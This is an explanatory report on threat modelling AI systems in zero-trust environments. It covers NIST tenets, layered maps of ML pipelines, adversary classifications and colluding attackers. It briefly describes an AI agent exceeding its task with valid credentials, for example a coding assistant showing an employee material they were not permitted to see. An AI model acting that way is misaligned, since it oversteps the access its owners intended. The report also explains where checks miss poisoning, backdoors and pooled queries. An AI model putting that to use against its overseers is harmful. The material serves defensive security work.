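# Threat Models for AI Systems in Zero-Trust Environments

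## What zero trust checks and how to map an AI system for it

Zero trust is a way of designing computer security in which a system authenticates and authorises each request separately, whatever the network location of the user, device or program making it. A threat model describes who might attack a system, where they can reach it and how it fails. Anyone who runs machine learning in a zero-trust environment needs both, because the people who designed the checks had ordinary business software in mind. The checks may well stop an attacker who must first steal a password. But a customer with a paid account can copy a model by sending it a great many ordinary questions without breaking any access rule, so an identity check would not stop them. A security team uses the threat model to work out which attacks the checks can stop and which they can't, starting with a map of the system.

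### Where zero trust comes from

Zero trust replaced a design that defended the edge of the company network. Firewalls inspected traffic there, and people who had logged in could then reach many machines. According to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), attackers who got past the edge could move unhindered from one machine to the next. Remote staff and cloud services had also left many organisations with no single edge to defend. US defence agencies had already published work on securing individual transactions instead, under the name "black core", and in 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against trusting a request because of where it came from on the network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, presented the approach as "zero trust" in 2010. A 2021 executive order directed US federal agencies to adopt it.

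Security staff mostly know the 2020 document, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by its number, SP 800-207. In it, Rose and colleagues define zero trust by its aim, which is to reduce uncertainty in making accurate, least-privilege access decisions for each request on a network that its designers assume is compromised. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its present task needs. Security people call the assumption of compromise "assume breach", which means designing as though some part of the system is already in an attacker's hands. Rose and colleagues concede that nobody can eliminate the uncertainty, so their definition promises less than the slogan "never trust, always verify" might suggest.

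Seven tenets fill the definition out. In shortened form:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it begins.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the identity of the requester, the state of the application and device, and possibly behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day or a reported attack.
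5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its own and associated assets, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and recur during it as policy requires.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

These tenets are ideals, and Rose and colleagues accept that a given organisation may not reach all of them. Campbell (2026) points out in *Zero Trust for AI Systems* that their document also doesn't cover model files, the history of training data or attacks on a running model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the tenets to agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools such as mail, files or databases. Under tenet 1, an agent's tools, its stored memories and the endpoints of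 the models it calls count as resources. Under tenet 4, the policy should consider the agent's authority, the origin of the instruction it is following, the value at stake and whether anyone can undo the action. Under tenet 5, the organisation monitors the agent's configuration, model version and memory for tampering. This interpretation is not part of the standard, but tenet 1 is broad enough to support it.

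The standard's tenets apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous public or consumer-facing services, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on internet users. Registered customers are a partial exception. A chatbot open to everyone is therefore partly outside zero trust on its user side, even if every component behind it complies.

The other detail is how often access is decided. The definition refers to decisions per request, while tenet 3 provides for access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference is small for someone opening a spreadsheet, but it may be large for a model that an attacker can study through thousands of queries inside one valid session. A reviewer should therefore find out which of the two the installed system does.

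### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital trains a model to flag suspicious X-rays, and every night a training job requests read access to the labelled images. In the standard's terms, the job is the "subject" and the image store is the "resource".

The request first reaches a policy enforcement point, the component that carries out access decisions. Here it is a gateway in front of the image store. The gateway forwards the request to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. Rose and colleagues split the policy decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator.

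The policy engine checks how confident the hospital can be that the request comes from the nightly job, whether the machine running the job has its security updates, whether the job may read this store, and whether the hour or the job's recent behaviour lowers that confidence. It feeds the hospital's rules and outside information, such as reports of current attacks, into what the standard calls a trust algorithm, then grants or refuses access and logs the result.

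If the policy engine approves the request, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway to open a path. The gateway monitors the connection and closes it when the session ends, or earlier if the engine withdraws its approval. This signalling runs over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the images.

The gateway cannot apply rules to traffic that has already passed it. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted equally. They call such an area an implicit trust zone, and they advise making each zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to what it protects.

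The sequence establishes that a recognised job, on a machine in good condition, had permission to read the images. No step checks the images themselves. If someone with the right to edit labels has marked two hundred tumours as healthy tissue, the request still succeeds and every log entry is correct. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents in supercomputing centres. It notes that existing zero-trust deployments concentrate on who is asking and in what context, and that a legitimate, correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task after hostile input has hijacked it.

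### The terms of a threat model and the stages of an AI system

An adversary is a person or group who might attack, and threat models sort adversaries by their access, resources and intent. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can supply input to a system, change it or read from it. A failure mode is a specific way the system, or one of its checks, stops giving the protection people expect. In the hospital, a dishonest labelling contractor is the adversary, the labelling tool is part of the attack surface, and the failure mode is that the gateway admits altered labels because the contractor had permission to alter them.

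Machine learning widens the attack surface. In ordinary software, the weak points are mainly network endpoints, operating system flaws and user credentials. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, contrast these with machine learning's training-data pipelines, a model's learned parameters and the inputs it receives in use. An AI system has both kinds of weak point because it still runs on servers and has passwords.

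An ML pipeline is the chain of steps and software that turns data into a trained, stored and deployed model. Campbell describes its stages in the usual order. A team collects and prepares data from its own records, public datasets, suppliers or synthetic generation. It trains the model, often on rented computing clusters. It then validates the model on data held back from training, packages it and deploys it. Validation normally measures how well the model performs and typically doesn't test whether it withstands hostile inputs or contains a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

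Training produces a model artifact, a stored file with the model's weights, its configuration and any code it carries. Once deployed, the artifact becomes part of an inference service, the running system that receives inputs, passes them to a model and returns outputs. Staff then monitor the service for falling accuracy, changes in the incoming data and odd behaviour. Many services built on language models also search a store of documents when a question arrives and pass the results to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it makes the system harder to map because data keeps entering long after training ends.

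### A map in four layers

The most direct attempt to apply zero trust to these stages is a February 2026 preprint by Robert Campbell, an independent researcher. The preprint server marks it as not peer-reviewed. Campbell checked that every threat in his design has a control and that every control addresses a threat, and he traced the threats to published lists. He did not test any controls in operation or have an attack team look for gaps. The design is useful for asking questions about a system, but it gives no evidence that a system built to it is harder to attack.

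The layers are data, model supply chain, pipeline and inference. Each has something that needs an identity. Files and datasets are identified by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content, and by provenance, a verifiable record of where they came from and what was done to them. A running job receives a workload credential. An execution environment identifies itself by attestation, a signed statement about its state that special hardware can produce. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* gives the identities and enforcement points in the table below; the two right-hand columns follow from each check's input.

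| Layer | What receives an identity | Where the enforcement point stands | What a passed check proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The dataset | Where data enters the pipeline | The data came from the named source, and nobody has changed it since the source or the team recorded its hash | The source was honest and the labels are right |
| Model supply chain | The model artifact | At the model registry, the store from which teams release models | The file is the one the signer signed | The weights contain no backdoor |
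| Pipeline | The pipeline job | Before training reads a dataset, and before deployment | A recognised job had current permission to read the data or release the model | The job's code and inputs do only what its owner believes |
| Inference | The execution environment and the model loaded in it | In front of the model | A known requester reached an approved model on a machine in the expected state | The request is harmless and the answer is sound |

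In the data layer the gap is easy to show with numbers. Campbell proposes a score, the Dataset Authenticity Index. A team cuts the dataset into n segments, D₁ to Dₙ, and records a signed hash Hᵢ for each. A function V returns 1 if a segment matches its hash and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average:

DAI = (1/n) × Σ V(Dᵢ, Hᵢ)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 segments and an attacker changes three of them after the team has signed the hashes. Three checks fail, the score falls to 0.997 and an investigation follows. If the attacker puts the same bad records into those segments before signing, all 1,000 checks pass and the score is 1.0. Campbell takes a score of 1.0 to indicate complete integrity, which is right only in the sense that nothing has changed since signing. A reader of the dashboard could easily think it also means the data was sound when it was signed.

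His score for models works the same way, except that it multiplies the results of its checks instead of averaging them. It checks the weights, the architecture and an inventory of the cryptographic components against their signed hashes, so a single mismatch lowers the score from 1 to 0. If a team downloads a model that already has a backdoor, signs the file and stores it in the registry, the score will stay at 1. Reading the code does not help much either, because a model's behaviour comes from its learned weights. The discussion of data, model files and build pipelines covers how well signatures and provenance protect against particular attacks.

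The pipeline layer is closest to what zero trust already does well. A training job is a program that requests access to a resource, so the hospital example applies with little change. The remaining doubt is about what the job does with its access, because if it loads a software library that somebody has tampered with, that code runs under the job's valid credential.

The inference layer runs two kinds of check at the same point. The first authenticates the requester and counts requests against a limit, which gives a definite answer. The second inspects the content of the request, for instance for text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and can only estimate whether there is a problem. Campbell acknowledges that this filtering is probabilistic and adds delay. For services that cannot wait, he suggests letting the request through and analysing it afterwards.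 That may be the right choice for a vehicle or a trading system, but a component that only logs requests does not enforce anything, so the map should show which points block requests and which only log them.

The preprint's general list has five enforcement points: data ingestion, training pipeline, model registry, deployment and inference. Its worked example, an assistant that answers from classified planning documents, doesn't match this list. It leaves out the training pipeline, even though the assistant runs a fine-tuned model, and adds a point after the model to inspect outputs. A team mapping its own system is better off starting with all six points and removing any that don't apply.

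In the finished drawing, as in the airport comparison, the stretch between one enforcement point and the next is an implicit trust zone. These zones can be long in an ML pipeline. A record that passes the ingestion check may go through cleaning, labelling, merging with other sources and weeks of training before the next check, at the registry, and by then nobody can isolate the record in the weights. The obvious remedy for a zone that long is to add another check inside it, for instance after labelling.

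### Maps drawn by assets

Foundjem and colleagues instead begin by listing what is worth protecting. They define an asset as any valuable logical or physical resource an organisation owns, and they arrange an ML system's assets on five levels.

| Level | Assets | Typical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets, models, source code, libraries, passwords and keys | Theft, poisoning, backdoors |
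| Software | Model APIs, applications, containers, virtual machines | Misconfiguration, programming errors, exposed credentials |
| Storage | Databases, file stores, cloud buckets | Weak authentication, poor backups, database injection |
| System | Servers, racks, computing clusters | Firmware without updates, side-channel attacks |
| Network | Firewalls, routers, gateways, load balancers | Misconfiguration, flooding attacks |

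They took the weaknesses from standard public catalogues of software flaws, so most rows would look familiar to a security engineer who had never worked with AI. This is the map's main strength. Campbell's threat model includes only threats to something specific to AI, such as a model or training data. It leaves out threats to general IT infrastructure, such as a document store with a default password or a graphics server with old firmware, even though either could give an attacker everything the four layers protect.

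However, the five levels put the training data, the finished model and the database password in one row, although these exist at different times and pass different checks. The table shows that a bucket holds training data, but not which job reads it, what that job writes, or where access decisions happen. It also does not show what an existing gateway leaves unverified. Foundjem and colleagues do assign threats to lifecycle stages elsewhere in their study, but they mention zero trust there only as one example of a cloud security policy among the traditional defences.

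*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes a broader case for starting with assets. It describes most existing frameworks as top-down, because they analyse individual attacks within a particular product. Its own method works from the bottom up. It begins with the critical AI assets, wherever they sit in a distributed infrastructure, and examines how both conventional and AI-specific weaknesses could affect each one. In practice, this means a team doesn't need to know the attack in advance. The team can examine what would happen if an outsider rewrote the vector database, even if it can't name the technique the outsider would use.

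Microsoft now gives its customers similar advice under the heading "Start with assets, not attacks". Its list of assets extends beyond files and machines to the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data, the integrity of an agent's actions, and the trust and safety of users. Zero-trust checks can't protect some of these assets. An enforcement point can control access to a file that contains a prompt, but it can't protect a user's trust, which a model can damage by giving a confident wrong answer to a permitted question. User trust still belongs on the map, if only so that the empty row for checks shows this gap.

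An organisation can use both kinds of map, starting with the asset list. Campbell's own plan for adopting the architecture has a preliminary phase in which an organisation lists its models, datasets, pipelines, endpoints and agents, and he warns that controls built on an incomplete list create a false sense of security. The four layers then add what the list lacks, which is order, direction and the points where something makes a decision. A team that already runs zero trust will probably find most of the surprises in this second step, because it shows the team's existing gateways alongside the things they do not check.

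### Assuming that the data and its supplier are compromised

Older advice changes how much weight the map should give a passed check. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written for security reviews at Microsoft, tells reviewers to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised. It includes the data stores, and the systems that host them, in the threat model. Poisoning means changing training data or a model so that the model later behaves as an attacker wants. The paper describes it as the greatest security threat in machine learning in 2019, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many teams trained on uncurated public data.

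Their example shows why checking the source is not enough. A company trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. Attackers then break into the website through a flaw in its database and can change the figures. The company still connects to the right site over a secure connection, so an ingestion point that only authenticates the source would accept every record.

This takes "assume breach" one step further than SP 800-207. Rose and colleagues ask designers to assume an attacker is present on the network, and they respond with stricter checks on whoever makes a request. Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers to assume the attacker has already written part of the data, in which case checking the requester doesn't help. Their questions are mostly about detection and recovery. How would the team know if someone had poisoned the data? Who can contribute to the sources?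 Could the supplier detect a breach and report it to its customers? Could the team trace a bad record to when it came in, quarantine it and retrain, or return to an earlier version of the model?

Taken literally, the advice leaves a team with no data it may use, and a small team cannot investigate every supplier. The advice works better as a test of the map. The team assumes that one supplier at a time is hostile and follows the arrows to see how far that supplier's data travels before anything other than an identity check could catch it. The dataset identities in the four-layer map, which include a hash and a record of origin, do not stop a poisoned record from entering, but the team needs them to trace which models the record reached.

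Microsoft's newer material is broader but less detailed. *New tools and guidance*, which announced the company's "Zero Trust for AI" programme around the RSAC security conference in March 2026, applies its three principles (verify explicitly, least privilege, assume breach) from data ingestion through to agent behaviour. It names new trust boundaries between users and agents, between models and data, and between people and automated decisions. Microsoft is presenting its own products and offers no measurements. The boundaries are still a fair checklist for mapping a system, since a map that shows only the boundary between users and the service misses the other two.

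### Common mapping errors

The retrieval store is probably the most common omission. Teams tend to classify it as data, put a check at the entrance to the training pipeline and consider the data layer done. But a retrieval store feeds the model while it is running, so a document added in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon without any training run, evaluation or release in between. The store belongs on the map both as a dataset that people write to and as an input to the inference service, and writes to it need to pass through an enforcement point. Campbell's worked example includes one there, although his general description of the data layer is mostly about training data.

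Evaluation data gets left off the map for a different reason. It looks harmless because it does not end up in the model, but it determines which model a team releases. Someone who can edit the held-out test cases, or read them in advance, can get a bad model released even when the team follows its release process correctly. Campbell isolates the validation environment from the others, but none of his enforcement points is specifically assigned to protect the evaluation set. Foundjem and colleagues list testing among the stages that attackers target most. That finding deserves some caution because their list also includes data collection, training and inference, which is most of the lifecycle, and because they relied on a language model to extract attack patterns from the literature.

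Each mail account, database or web connection that an agent can use is a resource with its own permissions, and so is the memory in which the agent keeps notes between sessions. A single box labeled "tools" would hide these separate permissions. It is enough to draw one line on the map for each tool and label it with whose permission the agent is using. The later discussion of prompt injection covers what an attacker can do along those lines.

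Some mapping errors involve the arrows between components. Many services keep their users' inputs and later train on them, which creates a path from the inference service back to the data layer. Marshall and colleagues ask, "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" If so, every customer is also a data supplier, and the previous section's assumption about hostile suppliers applies to all of them.

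Another error is to write "user" at the start of the request path when the authenticated party is a company. Marshall and colleagues warn that a customer or partner with legitimate access can build its own product on a model service and serve people unknown to the operator. Their example is a partner that uses a face-recognition service to produce deepfakes. The enforcement point correctly verifies the partner on every request but has no information about the person typing. The map should name the party the credential belongs to and show the unknown people behind it as a separate group.

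Small configuration files are also easy to leave off the map. The standing instructions given to a language model, the rules that filter its outputs, and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model) can all change behaviour as much as a new model would, and teams often store them in a repository with looser access rules than the registry. The map should also show the zero-trust components separately, because whoever controls the policy engine or the signing keys controls every check that depends on them.

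Campbell uses "Shadow AI" for the systems nobody listed, such as a model serving real traffic without registration, a dataset that entered a pipeline without approval, or an agent that somebody informally connected to a tool. He says that new AI resources appear faster than security teams can classify them, and that many zero-trust programmes fail in the discovery phase because the organisation cannot identify what it runs. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* summarises a roundtable where US federal practitioners described a similar problem and said that easy access to AI tools had produced a new form of unapproved IT. They also reported that agencies are only beginning to treat pipelines, training data and inference as part of the attack surface. The discussion was not for attribution and the summary contains no counts, so these claims are opinion, though from people who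 do the work.

Campbell's remedy is to update the inventory continuously from deployment records, gateway traffic and code repositories, with people reviewing the software's suggestions. Microsoft likewise advises teams to understand how the system actually behaves end to end, including its tools, memory and agents. A simpler version of both is to check whether each destination in a week of gateway logs appears on the map. If an address that received a model's traffic is missing, either the map is wrong or no one is guarding that system.

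## Classifying the adversaries

To use the four-layer map of where a system makes access decisions, a team also needs to know who might attack and what each attacker starts with. *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, the preprint the map comes from, sorts adversaries into external attackers, insiders, supply-chain adversaries and nation-state actors. The list works as a first checklist but less well as a classification, because one attacker can belong to several classes and some attackers belong to none.

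### The four classes in the preprint

Campbell defines external attackers as those with no legitimate access to the organisation's resources. They have to breach its outer defences or exploit an interface it exposes. They might copy a model by querying it, craft inputs that mislead it, steal credentials or tamper with software the organisation depends on. Insiders are employees, contractors or partners who have legitimate access and know how the organisation works.

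Supply-chain adversaries attack through vendors, tools, software frameworks and pre-trained models. To illustrate the scale, Campbell notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over a million models in September 2024, though he adds that this is not a count of the models companies deploy. Nation-state actors are the most capable class. They can stay inside a network for years, exploit flaws unknown to the software's vendor and run sophisticated poisoning campaigns.

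Campbell also gives each class a main enforcement point: the inference layer for external attackers, the model layer for supply-chain adversaries, and all four layers for insiders and nation-states. The choice for external attackers conflicts with his own description of them. A stolen credential may open the data store, and a tampered library arrives during the build, so neither attack has to pass the checks in front of the model. A team that followed the table for external attackers would strengthen the inference service and might not address the other two routes.

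### One attacker in several classes

"Insider" describes the access an attacker starts with, "supply chain" describes a route, and "nation-state" describes a level of resources, so one attacker can fit all three classes. An example is an intelligence service that pays an employee of a labelling company to alter medical images. Campbell's table lists compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, a technique taken from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), under both nation-states and supply-chain adversaries. The table also has rows for data poisoning, model tampering and prompt injection, which are attacks that could come from any of the four classes.

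The classes become a problem when a team uses them to decide which threats to leave out, though counting an attacker twice does little harm. Campbell's class descriptions mention data poisoning only under nation-states, so a small company that reasonably decides no state would bother to attack it might leave data poisoning out. But the hospital's labelling contractor can poison the training data using only the labelling tool.

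Paying customers are a more serious gap, because they have valid credentials and so don't fit the definition of an external attacker, but they aren't employees, contractors or partners either. Foundjem and colleagues divide adversaries more simply into insiders and outsiders, which has the same problem. They observe that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals can still use its public interface as a legitimate user, so a classification needs a category for such attackers.

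### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

One option is to describe attackers along separate dimensions and allow any combination. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, takes this approach. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attacks on predictive models, which classify or score their inputs, can have three goals. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely, reliable service. An integrity attack makes the model perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, such as making a scanner classify a tumour as healthy. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, including the model's own weights and architecture. Copying a model therefore counts as a privacy attack, although most security staff would classify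 it as a confidentiality attack. Attacks on generative models can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the developer's safeguards against harmful uses.

The capabilities are the most useful part for a zero-trust team because most correspond to a permission that someone granted. The right-hand column below applies them to the hospital's X-ray model.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Who might have it at the hospital |
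|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Anyone who can write to the image store, or an outside supplier of images |
| Label control | Choose the labels on the poisoned samples | The labelling contractor |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Someone who can write to the registry, or the supplier of a pre-trained model |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | A developer, or the maintainer of an open-source package |
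| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that the deployed model receives | Whoever operates the scanner or submits the image |
| Query access | Send inputs and receive outputs | Any clinician with an account |

Vassilev and colleagues call the label entry "label limit" because it marks a restriction. In ordinary poisoning the attacker controls both the sample and its label, whereas in clean-label poisoning the attacker can alter the sample but someone else labels it. The hospital might ask a second doctor to review the labels, which would catch a contractor who marks tumours as healthy tissue. The review would probably miss a clean-label attack, because the label is correct and the attacker has altered only the image.

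To use a backdoor, an attacker normally has to put the trigger into the training samples and later into an input, which requires control of both training and testing data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both. At the hospital, access to each is a separate permission, so the contractor who labels images should have no way to submit them to the live service. Even with this separation, an attacker can still plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly when an outside company does the training.

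An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and training settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and may only have query access. Gray-box attackers are in between, and may know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say people study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. But an insider may start close to that worst case, because a developer with read-only access to the model files and training data has most of what a white-box attack requires. Teams tend to worry about write access, but this is a reason to restrict read access too.

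These six adversary capabilities apply to predictive models. If the service uses a language model with a retrieval store, the team should also record who can write to the documents the model reads at run time.

### Seven fields for one attacker

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use a more compact description. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey.) They write a threat model as seven fields:

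TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

- **Obj** is the objective, such as poisoning the model, copying it, or membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- **Role** is the attacker's place in the pipeline: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider or client.
- **Cap** is either "honest-but-curious", for someone who follows the prescribed procedure but uses everything it reveals, or "malicious", for someone who departs from it.
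- **Opt** records whether the attacker adapts each query to the previous answers.
- **K_M** is knowledge of the model, from no access to white-box. For black-box and gray-box attackers it includes whether the service returns only a label, the top few confidence scores or all of them.
- **I** is interaction: no queries, one, a fixed number or an unlimited number.
- **K_D** is knowledge of the data, meaning how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the training set, and whether the attacker has correct answers to check results against.

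Duddu and colleagues collected 13 to 95 papers on each of seven kinds of attack to show that the fields can describe existing research. Choosing one value per field gives more than 50,000 combinations, most of them pointless, so a team should fill in the fields for particular actors instead of listing every combination.

The Cap field is particularly relevant to zero trust. In Duddu and colleagues' table of minimum requirements, an honest-but-curious client can copy a model, infer who was in its training data or reconstruct some of that data, while evasion and poisoning require a malicious attacker. The attacks open to an honest-but-curious client can therefore succeed through normal use of the service.

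A team can read two of the fields, the number of queries allowed and the detail of the answers, from the gateway's configuration, because the operator sets both. If the service has no quota and returns every confidence score to every account, even its least trusted customer has the strongest black-box access.

### When two weak attackers cooperate

Most threat models examine one attacker at a time, a practice Duddu and colleagues set out to challenge. They define collusion as explicit coordination in which one attack improves another. Suppose one customer needs thousands of queries to find an image that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier's other answers are useless to this customer, but a second customer who wants to copy the model could buy them, or the two could share the cost of the queries from the start.

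Colluding attackers can also act at different stages, one during training and the other after deployment. The first poisons the data so that the model memorises more of its training records. This makes it easier for the second, an ordinary client, to find out whether a certain person's record was among them. Duddu and colleagues found 28 papers on combinations of this type, and 12 on attackers who both act after deployment.

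Their clearest experiment involves two attackers with only black-box access to the target model. The second wants to learn a general property of the training data, in this case whether a demographic group made up 45% or 55% of the faces. When this attacker practised on imitation models trained independently on their own data, the attack was right 70% of the time on one set of photographs and 55% on another, where guessing would score 50%. When the first attacker supplied imitations copied from the target through its query interface, accuracy rose to at least 98% on the first set and 91.5% on the second. The 70% figure had a standard deviation of almost 15 points across runs, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain, but it is too large to put down to chance.

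Cooperation between adversaries doesn't always help them. Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to copy, and tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A copy made with 25,000 queries matched the clean model's answers on 89.6% of test images. After they poisoned the target at the lowest rate in their table, agreement fell to 84.4%. They had intended to use rates too low to damage the target much, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. The result supports the prediction for a badly damaged model but is weaker evidence for a subtle attack.

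A strong attacker needs a partner less. Someone who already has the weights gains nothing from a partner who copies the model through queries, and someone who has the full training set doesn't need a partner to reconstruct it. Collusion therefore matters most for the actors a team would rank low if it considered them separately.

In a zero-trust system, the policy engine normally evaluates each requester on their own record, and query limits usually apply per account. The same CIFAR-10 experiment suggests how much customers could gain by pooling their answers. A copy trained on 2,500 answers agreed with the clean target on 78.5% of test images, and one trained on 6,250 answers agreed on 87.2%. If the limit were 2,500 queries per account, three customers together could collect more than enough answers for the better copy without any of them exceeding the limit. The percentages come from a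 small image classifier and will not transfer to a large language model, but a per-account limit has the same weakness there. A team can look for accounts whose queries complement one another, though this may flag innocent customers with similar work.

The evidence has limits. Duddu and colleagues tested five combinations and describe their method for predicting others as a heuristic based on correlations. They also acted as both colluding adversaries in their tests. They maintain that adversaries already collude in practice, but their examples, such as criminals who sell stolen data for others to use, come from other areas.

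### Measuring resources

None of these descriptions covers how much money, time or skill an attacker has. The US research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of "operational capacity" for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its report on protecting advanced models from theft.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
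| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; the level also includes insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
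| 5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The definitions are still current. RAND reproduces them unchanged in its follow-up on the techniques and know-how behind models, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026).

The levels describe operations, and the same actor can run operations at different levels. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred level 4 operations a year and keep level 5 for a handful of priorities. A company will probably learn more by asking how much effort a state would spend on its particular model than by asking whether a state would attack. The budgets also understate what states can do, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little extra cost, as RAND points out.

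RAND acknowledges that its scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure. As a result, level 3 includes both a ten-person criminal group with a million dollars and no access, and a disgruntled researcher with little money and a valid login. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only partly. Grouping them is reasonable for planning a security budget, but in a zero-trust threat model it hides the most important difference, which is that only the criminals have to get past the checks. It makes more sense to use RAND's scale only for people and money and to record access separately, which would put the researcher, acting alone, at level 1 or 2 for resources.

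Insiders are a serious concern even when they have few resources. The 32 specialists RAND interviewed for the 2024 report generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Participants in the 2026 workshop were most concerned about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and drawing information out of staff. Their concerns included employees who accidentally reveal something in a conversation or a conference talk. They also thought even a level 1 attacker could exploit the risks from former employees, who still remember what they learned after the organisation cancels their credentials. A threat model should therefore cover careless insiders as well as hostile ones. These findings are expert judgement and don't measure how often insiders attack.

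### Five actors on one grid

The grid below classifies adversaries by starting access, resources, and intent. Starting access shows which checks an actor passes on the first day. Resources suggest how long the actor can keep trying and what further access they could buy or steal. Intent suggests which asset they are likely to target. The resource levels use RAND's scale, but the placements are estimates that a team should adjust.

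| Actor | Starting access | Resources | Intent | Fit among the preprint's four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying API customer | A valid account with query access | Level 1 or 2; a rival company might reach 3 | To copy the model, extract data or get around its safeguards | None |
| Labelling contractor | The labelling tool and the images in it | Level 1 | Money, a grievance, or no hostile intent at all | Insider, and supply chain if a vendor employs them |
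| Package maintainer | Release rights over a library that the training job installs | Level 1 to 3 | Profit or sabotage, or pressure from someone else | Supply chain, and external for lack of an account |
| State service | Often none, but it can acquire another actor's | Level 4 or 5 for priorities, lower for routine work | Espionage or sabotage | Nation-state, and any other class whose access it acquires |
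| Agent that exceeds its task, with no outside attacker | The credentials and tools its owner gave it | The scale doesn't apply | No hostile intent; it carries out its task in a way nobody authorised | None |

The policy engine has detailed information about the customer and can count every query, but it has almost none about the maintainer, who never sends the organisation a request. The logs record only the training job that loads the maintainer's library.

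For the state service, the access entry, "none", is the most likely to become outdated, because a state can recruit the contractor, put pressure on the maintainer or open a customer account through a front company. The rest of its row stays the same when this happens. A team should therefore test each kind of access twice, once with the resources of the person who normally holds it and once with those of a state.

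The agent is the hardest to classify because Campbell describes insiders as individuals, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary. It still belongs in the grid because its credentials reach the same resources whether or not an attacker is directing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a mild case in which an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase shows an employee material they have no permission to see. Nobody stole anything, and every request used a valid credential. The failure was giving the assistant wider access than the people it serves.

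Intent is the least reliable column. A team can look up an actor's permissions and roughly estimate its budget, but it can't inspect motives, and a contractor's may change quickly. The column is useful for working out which asset an actor would target, but it is a weak reason for deciding that someone is harmless.

### Ranking them

Campbell recommends ranking threats by exposure, asset value and mission. An inference service on the open internet faces more external attackers, while a training environment with no network connection faces more risk from insiders. Expensive or proprietary models and classified training data justify deeper controls than commodity deployments. Systems that support decisions about life safety, national security or critical infrastructure warrant defences against nation-states and supply-chain adversaries, whereas less critical ones can reasonably start with defences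 against external attackers and insiders. He offers no scoring formula, which is probably wise because multiplying three rough estimates would suggest more precision than they have.

However, his advice to postpone supply-chain adversaries is doubtful. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software supply chains as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capacity, because so much AI development depends on open-source packages that anyone can target. They considered hardware tampering much harder for attackers at levels 1 and 2. The package maintainer should therefore stay near the top of the list of adversaries even for a low-stakes system, while compromised chips can be left for later.

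The team should also value each asset separately, considering its worth to an attacker as well as to the owner. A hospital that fine-tunes a free, downloadable model could replace the model cheaply, but the patient images used for fine-tuning may be the most sensitive data it holds. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, so model theft is a realistic threat for organisations that train their own.

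It is easiest to start with exposure, because it rules out actors with no route to the system. If only workstations inside the hospital can reach the X-ray service, and it has no outside customers or agents, the contractor, the maintainer and the state service remain. The contractor ranks first, because a few hours with the labelling tool could lead to missed tumours, and later identity checks would not detect the change. The maintainer ranks second, because a tampered library could read every image the training job can read, but it would have to get past whatever review the hospital gives its software updates.

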